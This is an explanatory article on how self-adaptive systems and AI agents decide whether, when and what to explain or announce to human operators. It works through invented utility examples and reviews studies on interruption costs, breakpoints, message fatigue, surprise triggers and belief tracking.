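The two papers describe what an explanation does somewhat differently. In the 2020 paper, it helps the operator calibrate confidence. Ideally, the operator then trusts right decisions more and wrong ones less, so both rises in the rule are positive. The 2022 paper stresses knowledge of the system, which can help the operator with later decisions, unlike confidence in a single decision.

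That difference can change whether an explanation is worth its cost. In the web shop, an explanation that costs 20 points has a gain of −3.2 if its effect ends with the current rental. Suppose the operator remembers half of it when a similar rental comes up an hour later, and the system doesn't explain again. The second decision brings another 8.4 points at no further cost, so the total gain is +5.2. A planner that looks only one decision ahead would not explain either time.

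The abstracts of the two papers don't give a threshold for the delay or a figure for the gain, and they don't mention a trial with real operators. They support the claim that the method can decide whether to explain in a realistic plant, given an operator model. They don't show how often explaining would be the better choice in practice, or by how much.

### Choosing the content and the moment

The planner treats each possible content of an explanation as a separate tactic with its own latency and effect on the operator. Suppose the web shop can also send a short message that takes 5 seconds to read and raises the acceptance of right rentals to only 0.86 and the rejection of wrong ones to only 0.35. These numbers are invented too.

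| Explanation | Gain before cost | At 0.5 a second | At 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, 5 seconds | 7.4 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| Full, 20 seconds | 16.8 | +6.8 | −3.2 |

The full explanation is best when the penalty for time is below about 0.63 points a second. The short explanation is best from there up to about 1.48 points a second, and silence is best above that. As the situation becomes more urgent, the system should therefore first shorten its explanation and then drop it.

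According to Garlan, an explanation could include the goal, the chosen plan, the expected results, some reasonable alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and what would happen under different priorities. In his colleagues' example, a robot crossing a building explains that its route takes 5 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions. It adds that another route would take 4 minutes, but that the time saved isn't worth doubling the expected collisions and being very intrusive.

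This kind of explanation is called contrastive because it justifies a plan by comparing it with one the planner rejected. It seems especially suited to helping supervisors reject wrong adaptations. A supervisor who reads only that the shop will rent two servers can't tell whether the planner weighed speed and cost sensibly. If the explanation adds that a single server would save three dollars an hour and slow the pages by a tenth of a second, the supervisor can see that the planner gives speed too much weight.

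Contrasts also take computing time, because each alternative in the explanation requires at least one more planning run. To find the alternative route, the planner stops optimising travel time and instead makes it a limit that the new plan must satisfy. It then solves the planning problem again for the best plan within that limit. The method also penalises alternatives that are too similar to the original plan, since they don't show the trade-off well. The extra time may not matter for a robot about to set off, but for a web shop in the middle of a traffic surge, it adds to the delay before the operator can start to read.

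The system can sometimes explain an adaptation while carrying it out. Beyer and colleagues use the term real-time for explanations that a system gives directly and in parallel with its current behaviour. In the web shop, the software could rent the server immediately and explain the rental while the server starts, and the operator could cancel it if necessary. This avoids delaying correct rentals. A wrong rental runs for 20 seconds before the operator cancels it, and if those seconds do 40 points of damage, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.45 × 40 = 1.8. The gain becomes 16.8 − 1.8 = 15 points, compared with +6.8 or −3.2 for explaining first. This works only if the operator can undo the adaptation with little loss.

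The system also loses little by explaining while it waits for a different tactic to take effect. An earlier strategy rented a server, waited two minutes, and then asked the operator for the reserve machine if pages were still slow. Asking after an explanation was worth 74 points, after a 10-point deduction for the explanation's two-minute delay. If the system explains the possible request during the two minutes it has to wait anyway, it avoids that deduction, and the request is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, compared with 76 for asking without an explanation. If the rented server turns out to be enough, the explanation wastes only the operator's attention. A planner can find this opportunity only if it plans the whole sequence with its latencies, because deciding about each explanation at the moment of the request always incurs the full delay.

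### When the operator carries out the change

An operator in the loop doesn't judge a proposal but performs a task, so the rule has only one rise. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with an explanation, then

```
gain  =  (p₁ − p₀) × (utility of success − utility of failure)  −  C
```

In the opportunity-willingness-capability model, each p is the product of willingness and capability. The formula compares only two options, asking with and without an explanation. The system can often apply a weaker remedy automatically, so explaining is worthwhile only if it is also better than that.

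The first web shop example can show when explaining is the best choice. Connecting the reserve machine is worth 100 points, failing to connect it in time is worth 20, and renting a server is worth 60. Explaining subtracts 10 points. Suppose it also halves the operator's chance of failure, whatever that chance is.

| Chance of success without an explanation | Ask | Explain, then ask | Rent a server | Best choice |
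|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 54 | 60 | Rent |
| 0.4 | 52 | 66 | 60 | Explain, then ask |
| 0.6 | 68 | 74 | 60 | Explain, then ask |
| 0.9 | 92 | 86 | 60 | Ask |

Explaining is the best option if the operator's chance of success is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above that range, the operator fails too rarely for an explanation to be worth its cost. Below it, an explanation helps the operator a great deal (it adds 26 points at 0.1), but renting a server is still better. The planner therefore gives no explanation to the operators who would benefit from it most. The range shrinks as the cost of explaining rises. At a cost of 15 points it runs from 0.375 to 0.625, and at 20 it disappears.

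The news-website study by Li and colleagues concerns an operator of this kind. The website may face denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods it with requests so that ordinary readers can't reach it. The operator may not see what goals the system is pursuing or why it acts as it does, which can make it harder to do the task well. An explanation changes how effectively the operator can take part in the adaptation, and its main cost is that it delays action.

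*Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), an early report on this work, bases the decision to explain on what the planner knows about the operator's capability and on the cost of generating the explanation. The same two quantities determine the range in the example above. The invented table can't confirm the study's results, but it shows why capability has to be an input. A planner that assumed an average operator, with a 0.5 chance of success, would give an explanation even if the actual staff were half experts at 0.9 and half beginners at 0.1, none of whom should receive one.

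When requests suddenly multiply, the system may be unable to distinguish an attack from interest in a popular story. Suppose that an explanation costs 10 points in ordinary traffic and 20 during an attack, and that everything else stays the same. If the planner puts the chance of an attack at 0.3, the average cost is 13 points, and explaining is best for operators with a chance of success between about 0.33 and 0.67. If the planner instead models the traffic as an opponent who can attack at will, it has to count the full 20 points and should never explain. Li and colleagues used PRISM-games, which allows either treatment. A modeler who chooses the opponent model to be safe may rule out explanations during every surge, including harmless ones.

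The published abstract presents the website as an example of the approach and gives no figures for the operator or the utility. As with the plant, the study supports the method more than any particular answer.

The same group soon applied the method to another kind of message, notifications that prepare an operator for a coming task (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021, *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*). According to SoS-VO, the framework draws on cognitive science and describes a notification's effect by how well the operator comprehends the task's context. The planner determines when to send a notification and in what form.

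If a system can both notify and explain, its planner has to consider the two messages together. Suppose an operator has a 0.4 chance of success, success is worth 80 points, and each message halves the chance of failure at a cost of 15 points. One message raises the chance of success to 0.7, for a net gain of 24 − 15 = 9 points. Both together raise it to 0.85, for a net gain of 36 − 30 = 6 points. Each message is worth sending on its own, but sending both is worse than sending just one.

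## How are attention, delay and interruption given a price?

When the web shop's operator spent 20 seconds reading an explanation, the planner deducted half a point or a full point for each second. That single deduction combines three losses. The first is delay, because customers wait longer for the extra server. The second is attention, because the operator's other work stops. The third is resumption, because the operator needs time to find the right place in that work again and is more likely to make mistakes.

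A 5-second message causes a quarter of the delay of a 20-second message and takes a quarter of the attention, but the operator may need almost as long to recover from it. A planner with one price per second will therefore underestimate the cost of short messages and send too many of them. It is safer to add up the parts:

```
cost  =  seconds the adaptation waits  ×  value of a second to the system
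      +  seconds spent reading         ×  value of a second of the operator's work
      +  seconds needed to resume      ×  value of a second of the operator's work
      +  extra chance of an error      ×  damage the error does
```

Only the cost that the explanation adds should count. If the operator has to approve the rental anyway, the request interrupts them with or without an explanation, so most of the resumption cost is the same either way. If the rental would go ahead without approval and only the explanation interrupts the operator, the explanation's benefit has to outweigh the cost of the whole interruption.

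### Delay and attention

Delay is the easiest to price because its effect can be calculated from the utility function. In the DCAS example, a system that handled 600 of 1,000 requests per second with 3 of its 5 machines scored 0.56 points per step. If the operator adds a machine that handles another 150 requests per second, the score rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. Each step of delay therefore loses 0.08 points, and an explanation that delays adding the machine by ten steps loses 0.8. The loss depends on traffic. If three machines can already handle every request, a fourth only adds to the running cost, so delaying it loses no points.

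The utility function usually has no term for the operator's attention. One way to add one is to start from wages. If the owners' weights make a dollar worth 2 points and the operator earns 60 dollars an hour, each minute of their time costs a dollar, so 20 seconds of reading subtracts about 0.67 points from utility. This estimate is reasonable if the company can buy more of the operator's time, but during an outage it can't. The operator's time is then worth as much as whatever else they would do with it, including answering other requests.

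Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculated a price of this kind for one person who oversees several AI agents. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. The model has separate costs for delay, searching, notifying the person and the time the person takes to answer. In each period the person is available with probability a and can answer one question. If two agents can do nothing more without an answer, the less urgent one waits an extra 1/a periods on average because they share the person:

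```
price of shared attention  =  smaller of the two delay costs per period / a
```

For example, if the person is available half the time and the two tasks lose 4 and 1 points per period, the price is 1 / 0.5 = 2 points. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that included these prices cost 18 to 31% less on average than common rules for when to ask. A policy without them tends to ask too often and search too little.

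The notification fee also affects when an agent asks a person for an answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, delay costs 1 per period and the agent has no other work to do. It asks immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three unsuccessful searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent that still has other work may do best to ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. An operator's manager therefore can't judge a system only by how rarely it interrupts. Wang and colleagues assume all of these costs, so their results show how a cost changes behaviour but not how high it should be.

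Owners who can't put a price on an interruption can limit the number of interruptions instead. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of interruptions for each task and measures the user's burden by more than the number of questions. Such a budget implies a price for each message. Suppose the web shop may send two messages per shift, and three possible messages would gain 9, 6 and 2 points. It sends the two worth 9 and 6, as it would without a limit if each message cost between 2 and 6 points. The weakness of a fixed budget is that it is the same on a quiet night as during an outage.

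### The expected cost of an interruption

Microsoft Research worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, namely when software should interrupt someone to announce a new email. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, began from the difficulty that the software can't observe what a person is concentrating on. It can observe the calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and even the sound in the office. From this evidence, a Bayesian network (a model of how uncertain facts depend on one another) computes the probability of each state of attention, such as focused writing or casual conversation. The expected cost of alerting is the average over those states:

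```
expected cost of alerting  =  Σ  cost of the alert in state j × P(state j | evidence)
```

In an invented example, an alert costs 12 points if the user is writing and 2 points if the user is chatting. If the probability of writing is 0.6 and the probability of chatting is 0.4, the expected cost of an alert is (0.6 × 12) + (0.4 × 2) = 8 points.

Silence has a cost too, because an urgent email loses value while it goes unread. Horvitz and colleagues sort emails into classes of urgency, each with its own rate of loss, and average these rates by the probability of each class. But people check their email sooner or later without an alert, so an alert saves only the loss up to that moment. For an alert sent as soon as the email arrives, the net value is

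```
net value  =  expected time until the user looks anyway × expected loss per minute
              −  expected cost of alerting
```

Suppose the email has a 0.2 probability of being urgent, and each minute of delay loses 2 points if it is urgent and 0.05 if it isn't. The expected loss is 0.44 points a minute. If the user would otherwise look in 25 minutes on average, an alert prevents a loss of 11 points and causes a loss of 8, so the software should send it. If the user would look in 15 minutes, the alert prevents a loss of only 6.6 points, so the software should wait. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who checks the web shop's log every few minutes. The system should interrupt the supervisor with an explanation only if that is better than leaving it in the log, where it interrupts nobody.

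A system can also deliver several messages in one interruption. Horvitz and colleagues add up the values of the messages and subtract the cost of one larger alert. If three explanations are worth 5 points each, and delivering them costs 8 points each separately or 11 points together, none is worth sending alone, but sending all three together gains 4 points. They warn that this method overestimates the value if the messages overlap in content, as explanations of successive adaptations in one traffic surge probably would.

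The published tests concern urgency much more than interruption. Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails. For 200 emails from three days, its estimates of urgency correlated at 0.9 with one author's ratings. This is encouraging, but it reflects only one person's inbox and judgement. They had to assess the costs of interruption, and better ways of doing so were still in development.

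Later systems learned more of the probabilities from data. *Coordinates* describes a system that forecasts whether a user will attend a meeting and how interruptible they will be there. Users assign a dollar value to each level of interruptibility, and a default value to periods without a meeting:

```
expected cost  =  P(attends) × Σ P(level i) × cost of level i
                  +  (1 − P(attends)) × default cost
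```

If a user has a 0.75 probability of attending a meeting, and an interruption costs 12 dollars on average during the meeting and a default of 2 dollars otherwise, the expected cost is 9.50 dollars. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a related tool for phone calls, by Horvitz and others, that uses two trained Bayesian networks. Training can improve the forecast of where someone is and what they are doing, but it can't show whether 12 dollars was the right figure, because in *Coordinates* the user supplies it.

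People aren't very reliable at putting numbers on these costs. The 2017 survey cites evidence that some users don't mind interruptions at work that others find seriously disruptive. A planner could handle this with a separate model for each operator. Conflicting answers from the same person are a harder problem. Weber, Newman and Pollack asked people to rate visual and auditory notifications as they received them during several tasks, and later to rate the formats in general. The two sets of ratings appeared to contradict each other. Ratings given in the moment are probably the better guide, since the planner has to estimate a message's cost at a particular moment, but collecting them means interrupting the operator again.

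### Breakpoints and the time needed to resume

Researchers can also directly measure the resumption cost, which is the extra time and errors in a person's first action after an interruption, compared with the same action in an uninterrupted task. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) explains this cost with a theory called memory for goals. In this theory, the most active of a person's competing goals determines what they do. A goal that is set aside fades, so it takes longer to reactivate after a longer interruption. The memory of the last completed step also fades, which can make people skip or repeat a step.

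According to the theory, goals fade fastest at the beginning of an interruption. If an operator leaves a half-finished firewall rule to read a message, the goal of finishing it would therefore fade more in the first 5 seconds than in the next 5. This is a good reason to treat much of the resumption cost as a fixed amount per message.

A breakpoint is a boundary between two steps of a task. Earlier studies found that interruptions do less harm at breakpoints than in the middle of a step, probably because people briefly have less to keep in mind. Measurements of pupil size, which reflects mental workload, support this explanation and show that workload drops more after more complex steps.

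However, some boundaries are better moments to interrupt than others. Hirsch and colleagues had 48 psychology students make six quick decisions about digits in a fixed order, such as whether a digit was odd or even. Sometimes a letter task interrupted them for 2 or 4 seconds before the second, third or fourth decision. The researchers expected students to remember the sequence as two groups of three, which would make the boundary before the fourth decision the best moment. Resuming was harder when the interruption came before the third decision than when it came at that boundary, but it was also harder than when the interruption came before the second decision, inside the first group.

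Hirsch and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which one group of people watched videos of a task and marked its large and small breakpoints. When the researchers interrupted a second group at those moments, timing made no difference to how long people took to resume the task, but they were less annoyed and frustrated at the moments predicted to be best. A planner that counts only lost time would assign no value to choosing those moments. In another experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to the interrupting task when it came after the first step than after the second. Timing can therefore affect how quickly an operator responds to a message as well as how quickly they return to work.

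The effect of an interruption also depends on how often interruptions occur. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, people who were used to frequent interruptions chose the wrong step on resuming 4.9% of the time, compared with 14.2% for people who rarely had them. The comparison covered only the first 23 interruptions in each group, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. On uninterrupted work, the frequently interrupted group did worse. Interrupting an operator rarely may therefore make each message more disruptive but improve the rest of their work.

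*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. If a second of the operator's work is worth 0.1 points, a half-second delay would subtract 0.05 points and a ten-minute delay would subtract 60. The planner can ignore a recovery time of half a second, but if recovery took ten minutes, it would almost never interrupt anyone who was concentrating.

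The digit task is too simple to represent work in a machine room, and recovering one's understanding of a program involves much more than making the next keystroke. An engineer who wants a usable estimate of the delay an interruption causes should measure it locally, for example by logging how long operators take to enter the next command in an interrupted job and comparing that with the usual time between commands.

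People who supervise AI agents do a job much like that of an operator on the loop, and several studies from 2026 describe how it affects their attention. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily and often wait minutes for a result. Ten said they often watched the agent, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. These other activities often absorbed them for longer than they intended.

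Pu and colleagues then gave 16 people a side chat that displayed the agent's decisions while it worked. Participants felt less fragmented and spent less time away from the task, but they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. So even a message that arrives while the operator has nothing else to do takes effort. The web shop can avoid delay by explaining while a rented server starts, but it shouldn't set the cost of attention to zero.

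In *ParallelPilot* (2026), developers supervised several coding agents with and without a tool for coordinating them. With the tool, their average rating of how disruptive it was to switch between sessions fell from 4.50 to 2.69, and of how much effort it took to track the agents from 4.63 to 2.75. These ratings suggest that part of the effort of resuming work depends on the screen the operator returns to, so a designer can reduce it. However, there is no set rate for converting the 1.81-point drop in disruption into utility.

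*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These preferences are consistent with a message's value sometimes exceeding its cost, but the survey did not measure that cost.

### Preparing the operator in advance

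A system that can foresee a task can choose a good moment to tell the operator about it. In their 2021 paper on preparing people for tasks, Li and colleagues treat such a notice as a tactic. They address the problem that an operator who has to switch tasks may not understand the new task's context and may do it badly. Drawing on cognitive research on attention and context management, they model a notice that directs attention to the coming task, so that the operator can understand its context before starting.

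The planner has to account for the chance that the operator might ignore the message, the operator's level of training, and the state of the system and its surroundings. Li and colleagues apply the method to people and robots delivering goods together. They report no utility gain or trial with workers in their abstract, so the case for the method is that it combines these factors in one calculation.

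In an invented example, a robot will reach a gate in 15 minutes, where a worker has to take over its parcels. A newly hired worker manages the handover in time with probability 0.6 without preparation and 0.8 after reading a notice. A timely handover is worth 60 points more than a late one. Since workers read only three notices in four, a notice sent now has an expected benefit of 0.75 × 0.2 × 60 = 9 points. The benefit falls steadily to zero as the robot approaches, because the worker has less time to prepare.

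The worker is currently counting items into a crate. Reading the notice takes 10 seconds and finding their place in the count takes another 50, a loss of 6 points at 0.1 points a second. The interruption also raises the chance of a wrong count by 0.03. A wrong count does 200 points of damage, so this adds an expected loss of 6 points. For simplicity, we assume the worker loses their place even if they ignore the notice.

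In six minutes the worker will close the crate and scan its label, which signals to the software that the job is finished. If the planner shows the same notice then, the penalty is 1 point for reading it and 0.5 for getting started on the next crate. The planner could also switch on a small light above the table, with a penalty of only 0.5 points, but just 30% of workers notice the light and understand it.

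| What the planner does | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the notice during the count | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Sends it when the crate is closed, in six minutes | 5.4 | 1.5 | +3.9 |
| Switches on the light now | 3.6 | 0.5 | +3.1 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The notice is worth sending at the breakpoint but not in the middle of the count, even though waiting makes it less useful. If the crate needed more than about seven minutes, the light would be the best choice. The robot's call at the gate interrupts the worker in every case, so that interruption doesn't affect the comparison.

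Whether the planner should send the notice depends on the worker's training. A worker who has done the handover many times might succeed with probability 0.85 without a notice and 0.9 with one. At the breakpoint, the notice would then add only 1.35 points and lose 1.5, so the planner shouldn't send it, although the light would still gain 0.4. The result also depends heavily on how much an interruption raises the chance of a wrong count. If the increase were 0.01 instead of 0.03, sending the notice immediately would gain 1 point.

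### When operators learn to ignore messages

The chance that the worker reads a notice was fixed at 0.75, but it may depend on what earlier notices were like. After a week of pointless messages, an operator may stop reading them, including those that matter. Message fatigue is thus a cost that one message imposes on later ones:

```
fatigue cost  =  fall in the chance of reading later messages
                 ×  total value of those messages if the operator reads them
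```

Suppose the web shop expects to send 30 more useful messages this month, each worth 10 points if the operator reads it, for a total of 300 points. If one needless message lowers the chance of the operator reading each of them by 0.005, the expected loss is 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 points, so a message with an apparent gain of 1 point is not worth sending. A 5% chance that the shop will also need to send a warning worth 2,000 points raises the total to 400 points and the loss from fatigue to 2 points.

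To account for this loss, the planner's state must include the probability that the operator will read a message. That probability would fall after a needless message and perhaps recover after a useful one. The planning period must also extend beyond the current incident, or the planner will ignore how messages sent now affect whether the operator reads later ones, and it will send too many.

Field data on AI coding assistants suggest that holding messages back can help. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, one team delayed code suggestions based on feedback, and the share that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. The delay may have made developers less tired of suggestions, or it may only have removed badly timed ones that nobody would have accepted anyway. To isolate fatigue, researchers would have to keep the quality and timing of messages the same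 and vary only the number each person receives. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions during rapid typing, frequent corrections or many errors, which reduces interruptions at bad moments whether or not fatigue explains low acceptance.

A system can also keep the operator from ignoring a message by repeating it until they respond. In the simulated hospital ward of *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions*, participants could reject a nurse's question, but the nurse could ask again every 11 seconds until they accepted. An operator who accepts a message half the time will see it twice on average before reading it, and may lose their place each time. Repetition therefore makes sense for a warning worth 2,000 points, but by the second attempt a notice worth 9 points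 can easily lose more points than it gains.

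## How can the system tell that the operator needs an explanation?

Whether an explanation is worth its cost depends on what the operator would do without it, which depends on what the operator already knows. In the examples so far, the web shop's engineers supplied probabilities for these. A running system has to infer the probabilities from what it can observe, such as the operator's overrides and answering times, or follow a rule that doesn't need them.

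### Rules and monitors

The simplest rule is to explain every adaptation. It requires no information about the operator, but it makes sense only if the operator usually doesn't know what an explanation would contain and can read it with little effort.

Explaining on request leaves the decision to the operator, who knows best whether they are puzzled. This assumes that operators notice when they are missing something and have time to ask. The first assumption fails when a supervisor confidently accepts a wrong rental, because they see no problem to ask about. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, report that well-timed explanations improved team performance in an experiment by Chiou and colleagues, which compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task.

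The Monitor-Analyse-Build-Explain loop adds a monitor that looks for signs that someone needs an explanation. Besides requests and departures from the system's earlier behaviour, Blumreiter and colleagues suggest watching the person for signs such as a sudden change in how they use the system or a series of contradictory commands. If the web shop's operator connects the reserve machine, disconnects it and connects it again within five minutes, they probably don't understand what the shop is doing.

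Their worked example needs much less than that. A car approaches roadworks on the opposite lane, and the controller tells the driver to stop although the road looks free. Another car is already coming through the narrow section, and an emergency vehicle has registered to follow it. The monitor triggers an explanation whenever a car in the free lane has to stop. The designers worked out in advance what a typical driver can't see, so the system doesn't estimate anything about the actual driver. It therefore also explains the stop to a driver who can see the oncoming car.

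Schwammberger and Klös (2022) write in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* that the loop's decision can also depend on how rare a situation is and on the user's experience with similar ones. The system needs only a counter in its log to track rareness, but to track experience it needs a separate record for each operator and has to assume that an operator on duty during an incident learned from it.

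### Surprise as a trigger

An operator who knows the system well can still need an explanation when it does something they didn't expect. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system should anticipate such moments and explain before anyone asks, so that people don't mistake correct behaviour for a fault and lose trust in the system. Such an explanation corrects the operator's model of the system. To use surprise as a trigger, the system has to predict what the operator expects, which none of the rules above requires.

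Wang, Calandra and Klös tested whether surprise predicts wanting an explanation. Their robots use a belief-desire-intention design, in which the software stores beliefs about the world, goals, and the plans it has committed to. In their running example, a user asks a robot to move the used cups from the table to the dishwasher, and the robot drives there first because the dishwasher's door is closed.

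Thirty-three students and researchers read short descriptions of a robot doing something unexpected in a kitchen. For each scene, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The probability rises by a smaller factor. If the ratings entered the fitted model as 1 to 5, the predicted probability is 42% at a rating of 1, 71% at 2 and 89% at 3.

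Even people who weren't at all surprised wanted an explanation fairly often. That may be because saying yes in a questionnaire takes no effort, whereas a busy operator has to stop working to read an explanation. The study supports using surprise as a sign that people want an explanation, but a planner also has to account for whether the explanation would improve what the operator does next.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six types of explanation. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38 out of 5, while those that gave only the action or only the overall goal averaged 1.53 and 1.59. So even a well-timed explanation is of little use if it gives only the action, such as that the robot is driving to the dishwasher.

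To detect surprise, Wang, Calandra and Klös give the robot a list, for each action, of the actions that a person expects next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. In the web shop, the list for "rent a server" might contain "wait" and "ask for the reserve machine". The shop would then explain why it switches off the product recommendations to save capacity the first time it does so after renting a server, but not the second time.

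The list takes little effort to maintain, and the system can keep a separate one for each operator. But the system treats one explanation as enough, assuming that the operator read and remembered it. The list also contains only the order of the actions and not their circumstances, even though switching off the recommendations is easy to understand in a traffic surge and baffling on a quiet night. Wang, Calandra and Klös built a working prototype in simulation and left tests with real robots and more users to future work.

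A more basic limitation is that surprise misses some cases where an explanation is valuable. In the earlier web shop example, an explanation was worth 12 points before cost if the rental was right and 60 if it was wrong. A system that relies on surprise explains a right rental that surprises the operator, which may prevent a needless rejection, but it doesn't explain a wrong rental that looks routine, even though that explanation would be worth most.

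### Explaining before or after a failure

A system can also explain when it expects to fail. To do so, it has to monitor the conditions its plan depends on, which is usually easier than monitoring the operator's expectations. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with explaining after the failure.

In their scenario, a mobile robot in a factory had to pick up a screw and place it in a caddy, a tray for a kit of gearbox parts. The experimenter caused one of three failures by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the caddy out of reach. The baseline robot said only that it could not complete its task. The reactive robot said which step had failed and why, for example that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect one. The proactive robot checked its assumptions while it worked. When one no longer held, it said what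 the problem was and what it would be unable to do.

The 186 participants each watched three videos, which together covered all three robots and all three failures, and chose the cause of each failure from a list. The proactive robot's explanations led to the most correct answers each time:

| Cause of the failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
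| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Participants also trusted the proactive robot most, with an average trust rating of 4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for the reactive robot and 3.66 for the baseline. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and 7 the baseline.

These results don't show that explaining earlier is better, because the proactive robot also gave more informative explanations. It named the cause, while the reactive robot named only the failed step. Participants rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate than the baseline robot's (4.35 compared with 3.76), even though both gave their messages at the same moment, so the content must have influenced the rating. Content probably also contributed to the proactive robot's rating of 5.52. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers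 would have to give the same explanation before the failure to one group and after it to another.

The participants only watched, so the study doesn't measure the main practical benefit of an early warning, which is that an operator could refill the bin before the robot wastes time on an attempt. The trigger also doesn't account for what the operator already knows, so a worker who has just moved the bin would still hear that it has moved.

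### Measuring how far expectations have drifted

*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no test for surprise with a number. In the paper's game, a player searches a maze for buried treasure while drones scan the maze and recommend a route. New readings can change the recommendation abruptly, and the system has to decide whether to justify the change.

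The calculation compares the route the drones now recommend with the route the player presumably has in mind:

```
D  =  difference between the reward the system expects from its route
      and the reward the player expects from theirs, ignoring the sign

T  =  Σ  discount ^ (distance from the player)
      over all squares that lie on only one of the two routes

value of justifying  =  largest of  α × D,   β × T,   γ × D + κ × T

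justify if  value − cost > 0
```

The discount makes nearby changes count more. With a discount of 0.8, three differing squares at distances 1, 2 and 3 give T = 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, while three at distances 8, 9 and 10 give 0.41. Developers have to tune the four weights and the cost for each task. The system can't observe the player's plan, so it assumes the player still has in mind whatever the drones last communicated.

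Luebbers and colleagues base this rule on value-of-information theory, which normally measures how much information would improve a decision. Their formula measures disagreement instead. If a player expected to go left but would happily go right if told to, D and T may both be large even though a justification would not change what the player does. The rule is therefore best understood as measuring how surprised the player is and triggering a justification above a threshold. A planner would still need to estimate how the player will respond.

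Their main experiment contains some evidence that the trigger rule identifies turns on which people are less likely to follow advice, as it was meant to. Of 91 online players, 19 received no justifications, but the software still recorded when the rule would have triggered one. These 19 players followed 70.5% of the recommendations overall but only 48.5% on the recorded turns.

The other players received justifications at the moments the rule selected, and the results depended on the content. Some messages compared the outcomes of the old and new routes, such as the number of moves to the next treasure. Players who saw these found 8.9 treasures on average, compared with 6.3 for players who saw no justifications. Other messages showed the drones' estimates of where the treasure was. Players who saw those found 7.4, not significantly more than players who saw no justifications. They also took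 longer over their moves, 2.06 seconds compared with 1.35 for players who saw the outcome comparisons.

### Tracking what the operator knows

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden. Here, the hidden part is something about the operator, such as knowledge, trust or workload. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after every observation:

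```
new belief in s′  ∝  P(observation | s′)  ×  Σ  P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s
```

The sum over the possible old states s predicts how the operator may have changed since the last observation. The first factor then weights the prediction for each new state by how well that state accounts for what the operator has just done. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

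Suppose the web shop starts the evening with a belief of 0.6 that its operator knows the cloud quota is nearly exhausted. An operator who knows stays up to date with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't finds out from the dashboard with probability 0.2. The predicted belief is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The operator then overrides one of the shop's decisions. In this invented model, operators who know about the quota do that with probability 0.1 and those who don't with probability 0.4:

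```
knows          0.62 × 0.1  =  0.062
doesn't know   0.38 × 0.4  =  0.152

new belief that the operator knows  =  0.062 / (0.062 + 0.152)  =  0.29
```

A single override has reduced the belief from 0.62 to 0.29. Suppose explaining the quota costs 8 points and is worth 20 points if the operator doesn't know about it and nothing otherwise. The shop could also ask whether the operator knows, at a cost of 3 points, and explain only if the answer is no.

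| Expected gain | Before the override | After the override |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Explain | 0.38 × 20 − 8 = −0.4 | 0.71 × 20 − 8 = +6.2 |
| Ask, then explain if necessary | 0.38 × 12 − 3 = +1.6 | 0.71 × 12 − 3 = +5.5 |

The shop should ask before the override, because the operator may well know already, but after the override it should explain immediately. Asking is useful only because it gives the planner information about the operator, and none of the rules or surprise triggers can assign a value to that information.

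The calculation requires engineers to specify how operators gain and lose knowledge, how each hidden state affects what operators do, and how each message changes that state. An operator might also override a decision because it was wrong, but this model would count the override as evidence of ignorance, and the system would explain the quota to someone who already understands it.

### Trust and workload in a search mission

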